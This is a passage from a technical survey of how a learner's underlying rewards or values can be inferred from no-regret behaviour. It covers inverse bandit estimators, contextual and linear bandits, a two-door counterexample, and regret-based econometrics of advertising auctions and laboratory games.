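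When rewards are random, the learner needs longer trials, but the result is similar. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of *explore-then-commit*, in which the learner chooses at random for about T^(2/3) rounds, then takes the action with the best average so far for the rest of the episode. The exponent balances two losses. She loses at most T^(2/3) during the trials. Her estimates are then off by roughly T^(−1/3), so if she commits to the wrong action she loses about that much per round, or T^(2/3) over the episode. (The textbook's exact bound has extra factors for the number of actions and log T.) In a million rounds with two options, she would choose at random for 10,000 rounds, or 1 percent of them. That gives her about 5,000 tries of each option, enough to tell which is better unless they are within a percentage point or so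 of each other.

This learner has low regret on every bandit, but the length of her trial period does not depend on the rewards. Whether the two options are worth 0.6 and 0.4 on average or 0.9 and 0.1, she chooses at random for 10,000 rounds and then almost certainly takes the first option 990,000 times. A predictor who sees only her choices can therefore infer which option is better, but not by how much.

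Guo and colleagues conclude that a predictor can estimate rewards only if the learner's behaviour varies with the reward gaps, for instance if she abandons a terrible option sooner than a mediocre one. Low regret alone doesn't require this, but many standard algorithms do behave this way, and the researchers build estimators for cases in which they know the algorithm.

The same problem affects learners who keep some randomness in their choices. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, point out that once such a learner concentrates on one action, many different gaps lead to nearly the same behaviour. They also try to recover the learner's current beliefs about rewards rather than the true rewards. If the viewer's first three comedies were bad, she may keep avoiding a genre she would rate at 0.7 after a fairer trial. Her choices reflect her low opinion of comedies,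 and watching her avoid them for longer won't show that it is mistaken.

### What repeated choices rule out

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that with a no-regret learner they can't say anything in general about preferences beyond the preferred action in each state. That is right as a guarantee, but a particular record can contain more if the predictor knows f. Each time the learner takes action *a*, she adds its gap to her regret. If she has taken it N(a) times, then N(a) × gap(a) is at most f(T), so

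gap(a) ≤ f(T) / N(a).

Take 10,000 rounds and f(T) = √T = 100. If the viewer has chosen comedies 2,000 times, comedies can be at most 0.05 worse than her favourite. If she has chosen documentaries ten times, the bound is 10, which rules nothing out when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so documentaries might be nearly as good as thrillers or far worse.

The inequality shows that a frequently chosen action is nearly as good as the best one, but it doesn't show that a rarely chosen action is bad. A predictor therefore learns the most from a learner who keeps choosing several actions, and almost nothing from one who quickly settles on a single action, even though the second is the better learner. Economists use similar inequalities to bound what bidders in auctions are willing to pay, where changing prices provide more information.

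### Two doors

For problems with states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer Corollary 1, in which the predictor applies the copying strategy separately in each state. It predicts that the learner's action on her last visit to a state is the only good action there, and it guesses in states she hasn't visited. According to the corollary, the best-response distance is at most |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states. The paper refers back to the stateless proof and gives no separate one. The |S| term presumably allows for one bad guess per state.

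The bound fails in a small example that is not from the paper. The learner starts in a hallway with two doors. One door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 in every round, the other leads to a room that gives 0, and neither room has an exit. Opening a door gives no reward. The learner knows which door is the good one and takes it in the first round, so her regret is zero. With three states and f(T) = 0, the loss should be at most 3 according to the corollary.

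But the predictor must submit its first estimate before it has seen her do anything. If it favours the wrong door, someone acting on its predictions spends the rest of the episode in the room where the reward is 0, and loses T − 1, or 999 over 1,000 rounds. In the second round the predictor sees which door she took and corrects its estimate for the hallway, but the person acting on its predictions has already left the hallway and can't use the correction.

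A better predictor would have the same problem, because the good door could be on either side and the predictor has no evidence about which. Any predictor therefore has at least an even chance of being wrong in one of the two versions. Its expected loss in that version is at least (T − 1)/2, which exceeds 3 in any episode longer than seven rounds.

One might object, as with the constant player, that someone who already knows the door has nothing to learn. A stricter definition could require the learner to have low regret in both versions of the world. No learner can meet that requirement, because her own first choice would be a guess too, so the corollary would hold in this world only because there would be no learners for it to apply to. This world is essentially the environment that Arora and colleagues use to show that nobody can guarantee low policy regret. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues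 (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

The stateless proof works because the learner and the copier always face the same choice, so repeating her action gives the copier the same loss it gave her. With states, the copier follows a separate path. One wrong action can add far more than 1 to the copier's loss and can lead to states where the learner never shows what to do.

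The bound does hold on one reading, in which we score the predictor only in the states the learner visits, by the immediate reward of the action the predictor favours there, and measure the learner's regret in the same way. The predictor then loses at most 1 on the first visit to each state, and on each later visit it loses what the learner lost on the visit before, so its total loss is at most |S| + f(T). But on this reading choosing the wrong door carries no penalty, since both doors give a reward of 0 in the first round. Plaut and colleagues object to measures of this type because they count an agent that has entered Hell as a success so long as it does as well as possible from then on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately chose policy regret over such measures.

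### Mistakes that someone can undo

We can rule out the two-door world by assuming that any single mistake loses the agent at most some fixed amount of reward u, provided it acts well afterwards. In the two-door world, u is T − 1. If the bad room had a door into the good one, a wrong first choice would lose only the one round it takes to walk through, and u would be 1.

Researchers have stated this idea in several ways. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* considers environments that "forgive", meaning that the best value is still achievable after any finite sequence of actions. Arora and colleagues limit the environment's memory, so that losses depend only on the last few actions. They then show that a player can get low policy regret by repeating each action for a batch of rounds. With batching, an algorithm whose ordinary regret is of order √T has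 policy regret of order T^(2/3). In imitation learning, where a machine copies an expert, *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) calls a problem H-recoverable if, roughly, taking one arbitrary action and then following the expert for H − 1 steps leads to the same place as following the expert for all H.

Even if costs were bounded, copying the learner could still fail. If the bad room in the example had an exit, the learner would still go directly to the good room and stay there, so she would never demonstrate how to leave the bad one. A predictor that guesses wrongly at the start, and whose arbitrary guess for the bad room is to stay put, would again lose T − 1. Tossing a coin in every round would work better, since it would lead out of the room after two rounds on average. In a maze, where the way back takes many correct turns, random guessing could take longer than the whole episode.

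*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty for robots that copy human drivers. If a robot makes the wrong choice in a fraction ε of the situations it gets into over T steps, and no single mistake adds more than u to the total cost, its total excess cost is at most uTε. But ε refers to the robot's own situations, and the recordings cover only the expert's. A robot that strays into states the expert never visits has no example of how to recover. The paper therefore assumes that the expert visits every state at least occasionally, so that no state is more than C times as common for the robot as for the expert. A robot that simply copies the expert and errs in a fraction ε of the *recorded* situations then has an excess cost of at most C × uTε.

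A corrected version of Corollary 1 would thus have to assume that mistakes can be undone with little loss and that the predictor can find out how to undo them. The predictor could learn this from a learner who sometimes makes mistakes herself, or plan a route back if it knew the transition rule. Plaut and colleagues use an approach that works even when mistakes are permanent. Their agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, and under their assumptions its regret and its number of questions both grow more slowly than T. A predictor that can only watch cannot use this approach.

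## What more can be inferred when the learner's algorithm is known?

Many learners keep trying an action until they have enough evidence that it is worse than another, rather than exploring for a fixed period and then committing. This evidence builds up faster for a terrible action than for a mediocre one, so when the learner gives up on an action depends on the action's gap. A predictor who knows the learner's rule for giving up can therefore infer the gap from the timing.

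Guo and colleagues call this the *inverse bandit problem*. The learner chooses among K actions with random rewards between 0 and 1, and the predictor must estimate each action's average reward from a single sequence of choices. The predictor is given the best action's average reward, which fixes the zero point, but not told which action it is. Without that number, it can still estimate the gaps between the actions' average rewards. A predictor is most likely to know the algorithm when the learner is a program, such as one that chooses a laboratory's next experiment.

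### Timing the eliminations

*Successive elimination* is the easiest algorithm to read. The learner works in passes, and in each pass she tries every remaining action once. After n passes she allows each action's average reward a margin of error of

C(n) = √(2 ln T / n).

The learner drops an action as soon as its average is at least 2C(n) below the highest average, and continues until only one action is left. The predictor estimates an action's gap as 2C(n), where n is the number of passes the action survived.

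Suppose T = 10,000 and the learner drops an action after 295 passes. Then 2 ln T is 18.4, the margin is √(18.4/295) = 0.25, and the estimated gap is 0.5. This works because her rule restricts what the two averages could have been. After 295 passes the difference between them was at least 0.4998, or she would have kept the action. After 294 it was less than 0.5006, or she would have dropped the action already. One more reward for each action can change the difference by at most 2/295, so it was between 0.4998 and about 0.507 when she dropped the action. The predictor therefore knows the difference to within 0.01 without seeing any rewards.

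Most of the remaining error comes from the learner's own estimates. She averaged 295 random rewards per action, so the difference between her averages has a standard error of up to 0.04, and the true gap is probably between 0.42 and 0.58.

This method can miss small gaps. With two actions, 10,000 rounds allow at most 5,000 passes, so the margin never gets narrow enough to detect a gap much below 0.12. If the learner is still alternating at the end, the predictor can conclude only that the two actions are close.

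### Reading an optimistic learner

An *upper confidence bound* (UCB) learner never permanently rules out an action. In each round she adds a margin to every action's average and takes the action with the highest total. The margin is again √(2 ln T / n), but n is now the number of times she has tried that action. An action she has rarely tried keeps a wide margin, so she may choose it again.

Guo and colleagues treat her most frequent action as the best one. For any other action, they find the last time she chose it before going back to the favourite. The two totals must have been almost equal then, because she switched from one action to the other. The action with the lower average made up the difference with its wider margin, so

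gap ≈ C(action) − C(favourite).

If she had tried the action 62 times by then and the favourite 9,900 times, the margins are 0.545 and 0.043, and the estimated gap is 0.50.

The film viewer's rewards show how the two algorithms differ. Let thrillers, comedies, dramas and documentaries now give random rewards that average 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, and let her make 10,000 choices. (They had better be short films.) Leaving luck aside, she would try the three worse genres about this often:

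| Genre | Gap | Tries under successive elimination | Tries under UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedies | 0.2 | 1,840 | 310 |
| Dramas | 0.4 | 460 | 93 |
| Documentaries | 0.8 | 115 | 26 |

### How precise any estimate can be

No estimator can do much better than these two. Suppose all the average rewards lie between 1/4 and 3/4, and a learner tries some suboptimal action n times on average. Guo and colleagues prove that there is a second set of rewards, differing only in that action, such that any predictor's expected error for it is at least

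(1/16) × min(1/√n, 1)

under one of the two sets. This is their Theorem 1, and it holds for every learning algorithm, even one the predictor knows completely.

The proof compares two worlds in which the action's average reward differs by an amount of order 1/√n. Over n tries, luck alone can shift the observed average by about that much, so the learner can't reliably tell which world she is in. She therefore makes much the same choices in both, and a predictor who sees only those choices can't reliably tell the worlds apart either. The bound holds even for a predictor who sees every reward.

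In the other direction, Theorem 2 guarantees that both estimators have an expected error of at most

constant × √(ln(n√K) / n).

Someone who could see the rewards would average them and get an error of order 1/√n, so hiding the rewards increases the error by at most a logarithmic factor. By contrast, the no-regret assumption alone gives no information about the gaps.

The two bounds shrink at the same rate but differ in size. For 295 tries, the lower bound is 0.0036, about a tenth of the standard error in the example. Theorem 2 also requires an episode long enough for the best action to become the most frequent one. With standard margins, T must be at least 64 ln T times the sum of 1/gap² over the worse actions. For the viewer's four genres, this comes to about 21,000 choices, so the 10,000 in the table would be too few. The condition is stricter than necessary, since she would pick thrillers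 most often in far shorter episodes.

### Why a better learner reveals less

More tries of a bad action give a better estimate of its reward, but they also increase the learner's regret. With two actions and a gap Δ, regret R equals Δ times the number of tries of the worse action, n. Substituting n = R/Δ into the bounds gives an error of order

√(Δ / R),

ignoring logarithms. Halving the error takes four times the regret. With a gap of 0.5 and T = 10,000, the eliminating learner loses about 147 in total and leaves the predictor with a standard error of about 0.04. The UCB learner loses only 31, but the standard error is about 0.06.

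For learners with standard margins, observing more rounds helps very little. Over T rounds, they try a bad action a number of times proportional to ln T, so the lower bound falls only like 1/√(ln T), as Petriconi and colleagues point out. Going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million doubles the logarithm and reduces the bound by a factor of 1.4.

The error shrinks much faster if the learner explores more than she needs to. Guo and colleagues include a setting, α, that widens the margins by replacing ln T with (T^α − 1)/α, so regret grows like T^α instead of ln T. At T = 10,000 and α = 0.25, the term rises from 9.2 to 36. An eliminating learner would then take 1,152 passes to drop an action with a gap of 0.5, losing 576 units of reward instead of 147, and the predictor's error would be about half as large. A learner who cares only about her own reward has no reason to explore this much.

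The trade-off also affects which actions a predictor can learn about. Under successive elimination, the viewer tries comedies 1,840 times and documentaries 115 times, so the standard error for the gap can be four times as large for documentaries (at most about 0.066, compared with 0.017 for comedies). Both bounds are about 8 percent of the corresponding gap, because the number of tries is proportional to 1/gap².

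### Simulations and battery tests

Guo and colleagues first tested the estimators on simulated learners choosing between two actions, whose rewards averaged 1 and 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. They ran UCB learners 100 times at α = 0.15 and α = 0.25, over episodes of 500 to 5,000 rounds. Learners with the larger α had more regret, and the predictor's squared error was smaller for them. When they plotted squared error against regret instead of time, the results for both settings fell on the same line, with a slope close to −1 on logarithmic scales, as the √(Δ/R) formula predicts. In tests with four actions, the actions with larger gaps were harder to estimate.

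A more realistic test used data on protocols for charging batteries. A laboratory that has searched for the protocol that makes batteries last longest may later want to know how long they last under the others, without repeating the experiments. Each protocol is an action, and its reward is the battery's lifetime. Guo and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the lifetimes under each protocol, using laboratory data and physical simulations, and ran a UCB algorithm to search among the protocols. Average lifetimes ranged from 573 to 1,208 in one temperature regime, but only from 901 to 962 in the other.

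Over 250 runs with 20 protocols, the estimates improved as the search went on. One protocol did about equally well in both regimes, but its lifetime was easier to estimate in the regime where all the protocols were similar, because the program kept returning to it. The test supports the theory, but the program and its results were simulated, and the predictor knew the exact algorithm. Some runs lasted 25,000 to 70,000 rounds, and in a real laboratory each round would wear out a battery.

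In a similar test on gene-expression data, the error for one gene hardly changed as the number of genes in the search rose from 100 to 400.

### When the predictor knows less

It is tempting to skip the algorithm and just count. Good bandit algorithms try a suboptimal action roughly ln T / gap² times, which suggests estimating every gap as

constant × √(ln T / n).

Estimating an action's gap from how often the learner tried it requires a constant that depends on the learner's algorithm. If a learner tried an action 295 times in 10,000 rounds, the action's gap is about 0.5 if the learner uses successive elimination and 0.21 if it uses UCB. A longer episode wouldn't bring these two estimates together. Guo and colleagues show that the error of this estimator doesn't shrink as the number of rounds T grows, so the estimator is *inconsistent*.

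They attribute this to the estimator ignoring the learner's round-by-round behaviour. That seems only partly right, because their own estimator for successive elimination also depends only on how many times the learner tries each action, which equals the number of passes the action survives. Knowing the algorithm lets them choose the right constant.

If the predictor knows the type of algorithm but not the width of its margins, it can still estimate the ratios of the gaps. Suppose the viewer drops documentaries after 115 passes, dramas after 460 and comedies after 1,840. The unknown constant in the margins cancels out, so the gap for documentaries is √(1,840/115) = 4 times the gap for comedies, and the gap for dramas is twice the gap for comedies. Only the zero point and the unit of her rewards remain unknown, an ambiguity that Amin and Singh considered superficial. The service could work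 out that replacing one thriller with a drama is as bad for her as replacing two thrillers with comedies.

Inferring preferences from learners who choose at random requires a different method, since a single choice no longer shows which action scored highest. *Thompson sampling*, the best-known example of such a learner, takes each action with the probability that it is the best, given what the learner has seen. Petriconi and colleagues study a family of algorithms that approximate it. In one version, the learner's belief about each action has an average and a standard deviation, and the probability of choosing the action depends on how many standard deviations its average is above or below a threshold shared by all actions.

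Say she picks thrillers 70 percent of the time and comedies 30 percent. On a normal curve, these correspond to 0.52 standard deviations above the threshold and 0.52 below. If she has tried thrillers 300 times and comedies 100 times, and both her prior uncertainty and the noise in her rewards have a standard deviation of 1, her beliefs have standard deviations of about 0.058 for thrillers and 0.100 for comedies. She therefore believes thrillers are better by 0.52 × 0.058 + 0.52 × 0.100, or about 0.08.

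The predictor needs the learner's prior uncertainty, the noise level and her choice probabilities. It doesn't need her exact algorithm, as long as it knows that the algorithm is close to one in the family. It can estimate the probabilities by watching a learner who updates her beliefs only between batches of rounds. With four actions and 20 batches of 1,000 rounds, the paper's formula guarantees estimates within about 6 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. In a test on Thompson sampling, Petriconi and colleagues gave the predictor the exact probabilities and scored it only on rounds in which the chosen action and the learner's most frequent action each had a probability of at least 40 percent. The method thus works best when she is close to undecided, and it recovers her opinion at the time, which may be wrong.

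### Actions with features in common

A real catalogue has thousands of films, too many for a viewer to try each one hundreds of times, but a viewer who likes one heist film will expect to like others. A *linear bandit* models this by giving each action d numerical features and making its average reward a weighted sum of them. The predictor has to estimate the d weights. Guo and colleagues' estimators don't carry over, because trying one film changes the learner's opinion of every film with similar features.

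*One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) solves the problem for a learner that uses *phased elimination*. In each phase, the learner estimates the weights from that phase's rewards, drops every action whose estimated reward is more than 2ε below the best, and then halves ε for the next phase. An action dropped in the last phase survived the previous one, when the margin was twice as large, so its gap is roughly between 2ε and 4ε for the last phase's ε (about 0.06 to 0.13 if ε = 1/32). The predictor takes d actions from this group, assigns each the same estimated reward, and solves for the weights.

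The d actions need to differ enough from one another. If they are nearly identical, small errors in their rewards turn into large errors in the weights. But every action that survives until the last phase is almost as good as the best one, and such actions tend to resemble it. How serious this is depends on the shape of the action set, which Guha and colleagues describe with a number ω > 1. The relative error in the weights is of order

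T^(−(ω−1)/(2ω)).

As ω grows, the guaranteed rate approaches T^(−1/2), which matches the dependence on T in their lower bound of order √(d/T). If the actions lie on a sphere, an action whose reward is ε below the best is at an angle of order √ε from it. Then ω is 2 and the guaranteed rate is only T^(−1/4).

In simulations with 4,000 actions on a sphere, the error fell faster than that, at rates between T^(−0.43) and T^(−0.49). With three features, the predictor's relative error was 0.011, compared with 0.002 for the learner's own final estimate. With eight features, the predictor's error was lower than the learner's, at 0.28 compared with 1.14, probably because the learner's final estimate uses only the last phase, when the remaining actions are similar. The predictor also has an advantage because the method gives it the best action and its reward.

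The results were weaker on preferences derived from real film ratings. Guha and colleagues took 6,000 users and 4,000 films from the MovieLens dataset, reduced the ratings to a few features per film, and simulated learners with the tastes of ten randomly chosen users. The relative error was 0.29 with two features and 0.50 with eight. An error of 0.50 means that the distance between the estimated and true weight vectors is half the length of the true one.

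### Menus that change

In a *contextual bandit*, the available options or their features change from round to round, as when a service shows a new selection every evening. An early method for this setting, *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021), treats the learner's beliefs as hidden variables. It alternates between sampling a plausible history of beliefs and re-estimating the reward weights. Guha and colleagues note that it works well in experiments but is not guaranteed to converge to the truth.

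Xu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *IBCB*, replace the sampling with a set of inequalities. Their learner updates its weights only between batches. If it uses UCB and chooses film 1 over film 2, then

estimated value of film 1 + bonus 1 ≥ estimated value of film 2 + bonus 2,

where the bonus is the UCB margin. The predictor can calculate the bonuses from the features of earlier choices. If the unfamiliar film had a bonus larger by 0.3 and the learner still took the familiar one, it must have estimated the familiar one to be better by at least 0.3. The bonuses give the estimates their scale. Without them, setting all the weights to zero would satisfy every inequality.

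The learner's estimates depend on rewards the predictor can't see, so Xu and colleagues substitute the average rewards that the true weights would produce. Every inequality then becomes a linear constraint on those weights. They find the smallest weights that satisfy all the constraints by solving a standard quadratic programme. They also show that a Thompson sampler follows the same rule with a random multiplier on the bonus. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the method beat several imitation-learning algorithms and ran much faster.

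The substitution isn't strictly valid, because the learner responded to the rewards it actually received. If its first few comedies were unusually bad, it may have avoided comedies more than their average reward would justify, and the true weights would then violate some constraints. Choosing the smallest weights also tends to understate how much the learner cares about each feature.

### Throwing away the early choices

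The methods so far get their information from exploration. *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards* (Kong, Zhang and Shen, 2026) instead discards the first B rounds and looks for the weights whose recommendations agree most often with the learner's choices in the remaining L = T − B rounds. This method, which the paper calls *suffix imitation*, doesn't require knowledge of the learner's algorithm, but it assumes that after round B, she takes a suboptimal action with probability at most η in every context, with η below 1/2.

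She then takes the best option with probability at least 1 − η, and any other option with probability at most η. Recommending the wrong option in some context therefore lowers the expected agreement there by at least 1 − 2η. With K options and d features, this leads to a bound on the average reward lost by following the predictor's recommendations in new contexts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

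constant / (1 − 2η) × √((d ln K × ln L + ln(1/δ)) / L).

Choosing B involves a trade-off, because discarding more rounds lowers η but leaves less data. The first factor multiplies the bound by 5 at η = 0.4, but by only 1.25 at η = 0.1. Kong and colleagues show that the exact choice matters little in the long run. If the learner's regret is of order √T, the best option always beats the others by some minimum gap, and B grows like T^α for any α between 0 and 1, the loss is of order √(d ln K / T) up to logarithmic factors. The average regret of a learner who sees the rewards typically shrinks at the same 1/√T rate.

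The derivation depends on its assumption more than the paper suggests. Kong and colleagues argue that low-regret learners satisfy it automatically, because every mistake adds at least the minimum gap to regret, so a low-regret learner can't make many. This limits the average number of mistakes, but not the probability of a mistake in each later round or in each context. A learner could choose badly for √T rounds near the end, or always choose badly in one rare context, and still have low regret. The proof rules out late mistakes by assuming that the error rate never rises.

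Kong and colleagues tested the method on simulated UCB and Thompson sampling learners with 50 features, 200 options and 10,000 rounds. They measured error by how far the direction of the estimated weights was from the true direction. The estimates were worse than the learner's own when the method used all the data or discarded nearly all of it. The best cutoff gave an error similar to the learner's, but finding it required knowing the true weights. A fixed rule of B = T^0.9, which discards 3,981 of the 10,000 rounds, did badly in short episodes but clearly beat using all the data in long ones. The method worked even though the simulations drew features from a continuous distribution, which meant there was no minimum gap between the best two options.

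A predictor can't check the assumption directly, because it doesn't know which choices were mistakes. Kong and colleagues instead check whether the learner becomes more predictable. In their simulations, a model fitted to her choices was about 10 percentage points more accurate in the last 30 percent of the episode than in the first 30 percent. This is weak evidence for the assumption, since a learner who settles on the wrong option also becomes predictable.

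Suffix imitation gets most of its information from changes in the menu. With the film viewer's fixed menu of four genres, it would find only her favourite. If she were known to use successive elimination or UCB, the choices that suffix imitation discards would reveal the gaps between genres.

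## When can no-regret behaviour reveal how much something is worth?

A predictor can estimate how much a learner values something without knowing her algorithm if the learner pays for what she gets and the predictor knows what her alternatives would have brought her and cost. Online advertising auctions meet both conditions. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) used these auctions to estimate what a click is worth to an advertiser, assuming only that she bids with little regret.

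### One unknown, many alternative bids

A search engine auctions the advertising positions on the results page for each query. Each advertiser bids an amount per click, and higher bids tend to win positions that attract more clicks. Under the usual rule, the *generalised second-price auction* (GSP), an advertiser pays for each click the lowest bid that would have kept her position. Her value per click, v, is private. The search engine knows the bids, the rules and the click probabilities, so it can calculate how many clicks any other bid would have brought her and what she would have paid for them.

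Suppose she had made some fixed bid b′ all week instead of her actual bids. Let ΔP be the change in her clicks and ΔC the change in her costs. She would have gained v × ΔP − ΔC. If her regret is at most ε, no fixed bid would have gained her more than ε, so for every b′

v × ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε.

Suppose a higher bid would have brought the bidder 10 more clicks for $20 more, and a lower bid would have brought 8 fewer clicks for $12 less. If she has zero regret, her value per click, v, must satisfy 10v ≤ 20 and 8v ≥ 12, so it is between $1.50 and $2.00. If she may have up to $2 of regret, the inequalities become 10v ≤ 22 and 8v ≥ 10, and the range widens to $1.25 to $2.20.

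Each alternative bid rules out the pairs (v, ε) on one side of a straight line. The remaining pairs form a convex set, which Nekipelov and colleagues call the *rationalizable set*. This set may contain no pair with zero regret. Suppose the advertiser kept changing her bid, and a steady bid in the middle would have brought 2 more clicks for $1 more. Zero regret would then require a value of at most $0.50, which contradicts the minimum of $1.50. The smallest regret that fits all three alternatives is $1.60, which requires a value of $1.30.

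These calculations hold the rival bids fixed, so they use the older definition of regret rather than policy regret. Regret can be negative, because an advertiser who times her bids well can earn more than she would have by repeating any single bid.

### Why the gaps no longer stay hidden

In the bandit problem where Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that gaps cannot be recovered, every action has its own unknown reward. In the auction, the payoff from every bid depends on the same unknown, the value of a click to the advertiser, so even bids she never made are informative. If she makes the same bid all week and has no regret, the analyst still learns that a click is worth between $1.50 and $2.00 to her.

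Money also settles the unit, because doubling the value of a click while prices stay the same makes more clicks worth buying.

The range is narrow only if the alternatives are close in price. If the higher bid had offered extra clicks at $1.80 each and the lower bid had saved $1.70 per lost click, zero regret would have left a range of 10 cents. If every bid won the same clicks, the analyst would learn nothing about v. The method also works only if her value stays constant over the period and she is paying only for clicks. Nekipelov and colleagues warn that in general games, where the private information can take any form, the set of consistent values may have no convenient shape.

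Dropping the assumption that bidders have reached an equilibrium adds little statistical error. With N sampled auctions and mild smoothness conditions, the error in the estimated set is of order (log N / N)^(1/3), compared with N^(−1/3) for an earlier method that assumes equilibrium. In both cases, halving the error takes roughly eight times as much data.

### Advertisers on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to nine Bing advertising accounts from one industry over a week. They chose accounts whose bids changed often, up to several times an hour, because software was probably setting them. An account contains many listings, each with its own advertisement and bid. For each listing, they found the value per click that minimized regret, measured as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

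Advertisers bid about 60 percent of their estimated value on average. For about 30 percent of the listings, the smallest regret was almost zero or negative. For the other 70 percent, it was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40 percent, and Nekipelov and colleagues interpret these listings as still learning. Among these, listings with more regret tended to bid a slightly smaller share of their value.

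The regret figures are lower limits, because the method picks whichever value makes the bidding look best. So about half of the listings fell short of the best fixed bid by at least a tenth, whatever their true values were, and the no-regret assumption described many listings poorly over that week. The estimated values also could not be checked, because only the advertisers knew the true ones.

### Bidders with known values

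Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, could check the estimates because they had assigned the values. They had 120 people bid in groups of five, in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. A click was worth 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, depending on the player. Half of the groups used the GSP rule and half used the *VCG* rule, which sets payments so that bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do. Some players knew their value, and others had to work it out from their earnings.

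The players never settled into an equilibrium. They changed their bids more often as time went on, even when they knew their value and the rule rewarded honest bidding. But their regret fell. In the second half of the session, players with the highest value lost less than 6 percent of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value lost more than 50 percent.

The low-value players bid too much. Sensible bids would have kept them in the worst positions throughout the session, and Nisan and Noti suggest that they found this frustrating and kept trying to win. Since the experimenters assigned the values at random, differences between the people can't explain the pattern. Some of the high-regret listings in the Bing results may likewise have belonged to advertisers with low values rather than to advertisers who were still learning.

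Nisan and Noti then estimated each player's value by minimising regret over the second half of the auctions. The typical error (root mean square, as a share of the true value) was 23.4 percent under VCG, the same as for averaging the player's bids. Under GSP it was 25.5 percent, compared with 28.9 and 30.6 percent for two methods that assume equilibrium. Only the difference from 30.6 percent was statistically significant.

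Errors were largest for the players with the most regret. Under VCG, the errors were about 40 percent for the lowest value and 13 percent for the highest. Under GSP, the method overestimated the lowest value by 37 percent on average, giving about 29 coins instead of 21. A player who persistently overbids looks like someone who values clicks more. Dividing those estimates by 1.37 would remove the average error, but calculating that factor requires knowing the true values.

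### Quantal regret

People reduce their regret without minimising it, so the value with the least regret needn't be the most plausible one. Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, instead average over all possible values and give those with less regret more weight:

estimate = Σᵥ v × exp(−λ × regret(v)) / Σᵥ exp(−λ × regret(v)).

This resembles the Boltzmann formula, but it uses the regret of a whole sequence of choices instead of the reward of one choice. At λ = 0 the estimate is the middle of the range the analyst started with, and as λ grows it approaches the value with the least regret. The researchers suggest setting λ to 1/Δ, where Δ is a payoff difference that people would notice, perhaps 3 percent of a typical payoff.

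They illustrate the method with a two-player game from an earlier laboratory experiment. One player chooses Up or Down while the other chooses Left or Right. Up pays an unknown amount x against Left and nothing against Right, while Down pays 9 and 10. Over 200 rounds, the players in one session chose as follows:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 7% | 4% |
| Down | 61% | 28% |

If x were 13, the first player would have earned 9.20 per round, compared with 9.32 for always choosing Down and 8.84 for always choosing Up. Her regret would be 0.12, the lowest for any whole-number value of x. Regret rises much faster above 13 than below it, reaching 1.47 at x = 16 but only 0.33 at x = 10, so if 13 is wrong, the true value is more likely to be lower. With λ = 3, the weighted average is 10.2. The true value was 10, and the equilibrium method gave 13.7.

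Over 108 sessions of such games and all 120 bidders, the root mean square errors were:

| Data | Equilibrium | Minimum regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player games (payoff units) | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| VCG auctions (coins) | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| GSP auctions (coins) | 9.73 and 9.87 | 8.02 | 5.09 |

A simple baseline for the auction figures is to guess 30.5 coins for everyone, the midpoint of the 1 to 60 range the analysts considered, without looking at any bids. This would have given an error of 8.8. Under GSP, both equilibrium methods did worse than this baseline, and minimum regret did only slightly better. Quantal regret clearly beat it, though part of its advantage over the other methods probably comes from pulling extreme estimates towards the middle, where the true values happened to be.

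Quantal regret kept its lead for a wide range of λ but not for every task. In games where the two players' payoffs always added up to a known total, using that total reduced the minimum-regret method's error to 1.66, compared with 1.94 for quantal regret. Nash equilibrium is also a weak benchmark when the players are human, so Noti's *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* compares quantal regret with methods based on behavioural models of equilibrium.

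### Separate values, changing prices

An advertiser's options may not all depend on a single number. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) returns to a bandit in which every action has its own unknown value, but gives each action a publicly visible price that changes from round to round. If the film viewer takes a thriller when it costs 0.1 more than a comedy, and a comedy when the thriller costs 0.3 more, then, ignoring regret, the thriller is worth between 0.1 and 0.3 more to the viewer. The changing prices put bounds on differences in value, much as the alternative bids put bounds on value in the auction.

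The predictor keeps every list of values that fits the learner's choices and her regret limit f(T). At today's prices, it then predicts the action that is best under the largest share of those lists. Alaei and colleagues prove that anyone following the predictions would have total regret of order k⁴ × (f(T) + 1) × log T, where k is the number of actions. If the best action always beats the others by a minimum margin, this bound also limits the number of wrong predictions. Any predictor can be made to lose k/4, even if the learner never errs, because prices can keep bringing in actions it has never seen her choose.

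The guarantee is weak in practice. With four actions and f(T) = √T, and leaving out the constant, the bound on average loss doesn't fall below 1 per round until about 18 million rounds. The guarantee also applies only to the predictions, not to the viewer's values. If thrillers are always cheaper than comedies, the predictor may never learn how much more the viewer likes thrillers, though it can predict accurately without that information.

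### Other games

Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, extend the approach from auctions to repeated games in general, including those with private information. They prove that players' average regret vanishes if and only if the long-run frequencies of play approach a set of equilibria in which no player, knowing only her own private information, would gain by committing to one fixed action. The analyst keeps every set of payoffs under which the observed frequencies could belong to such an equilibrium. To allow for players who are still learning, Lomys and Magnolfi permit some regret and set the amount using the known convergence rates of learning algorithms, whereas the Bing study looked for the smallest regret that fitted the data.

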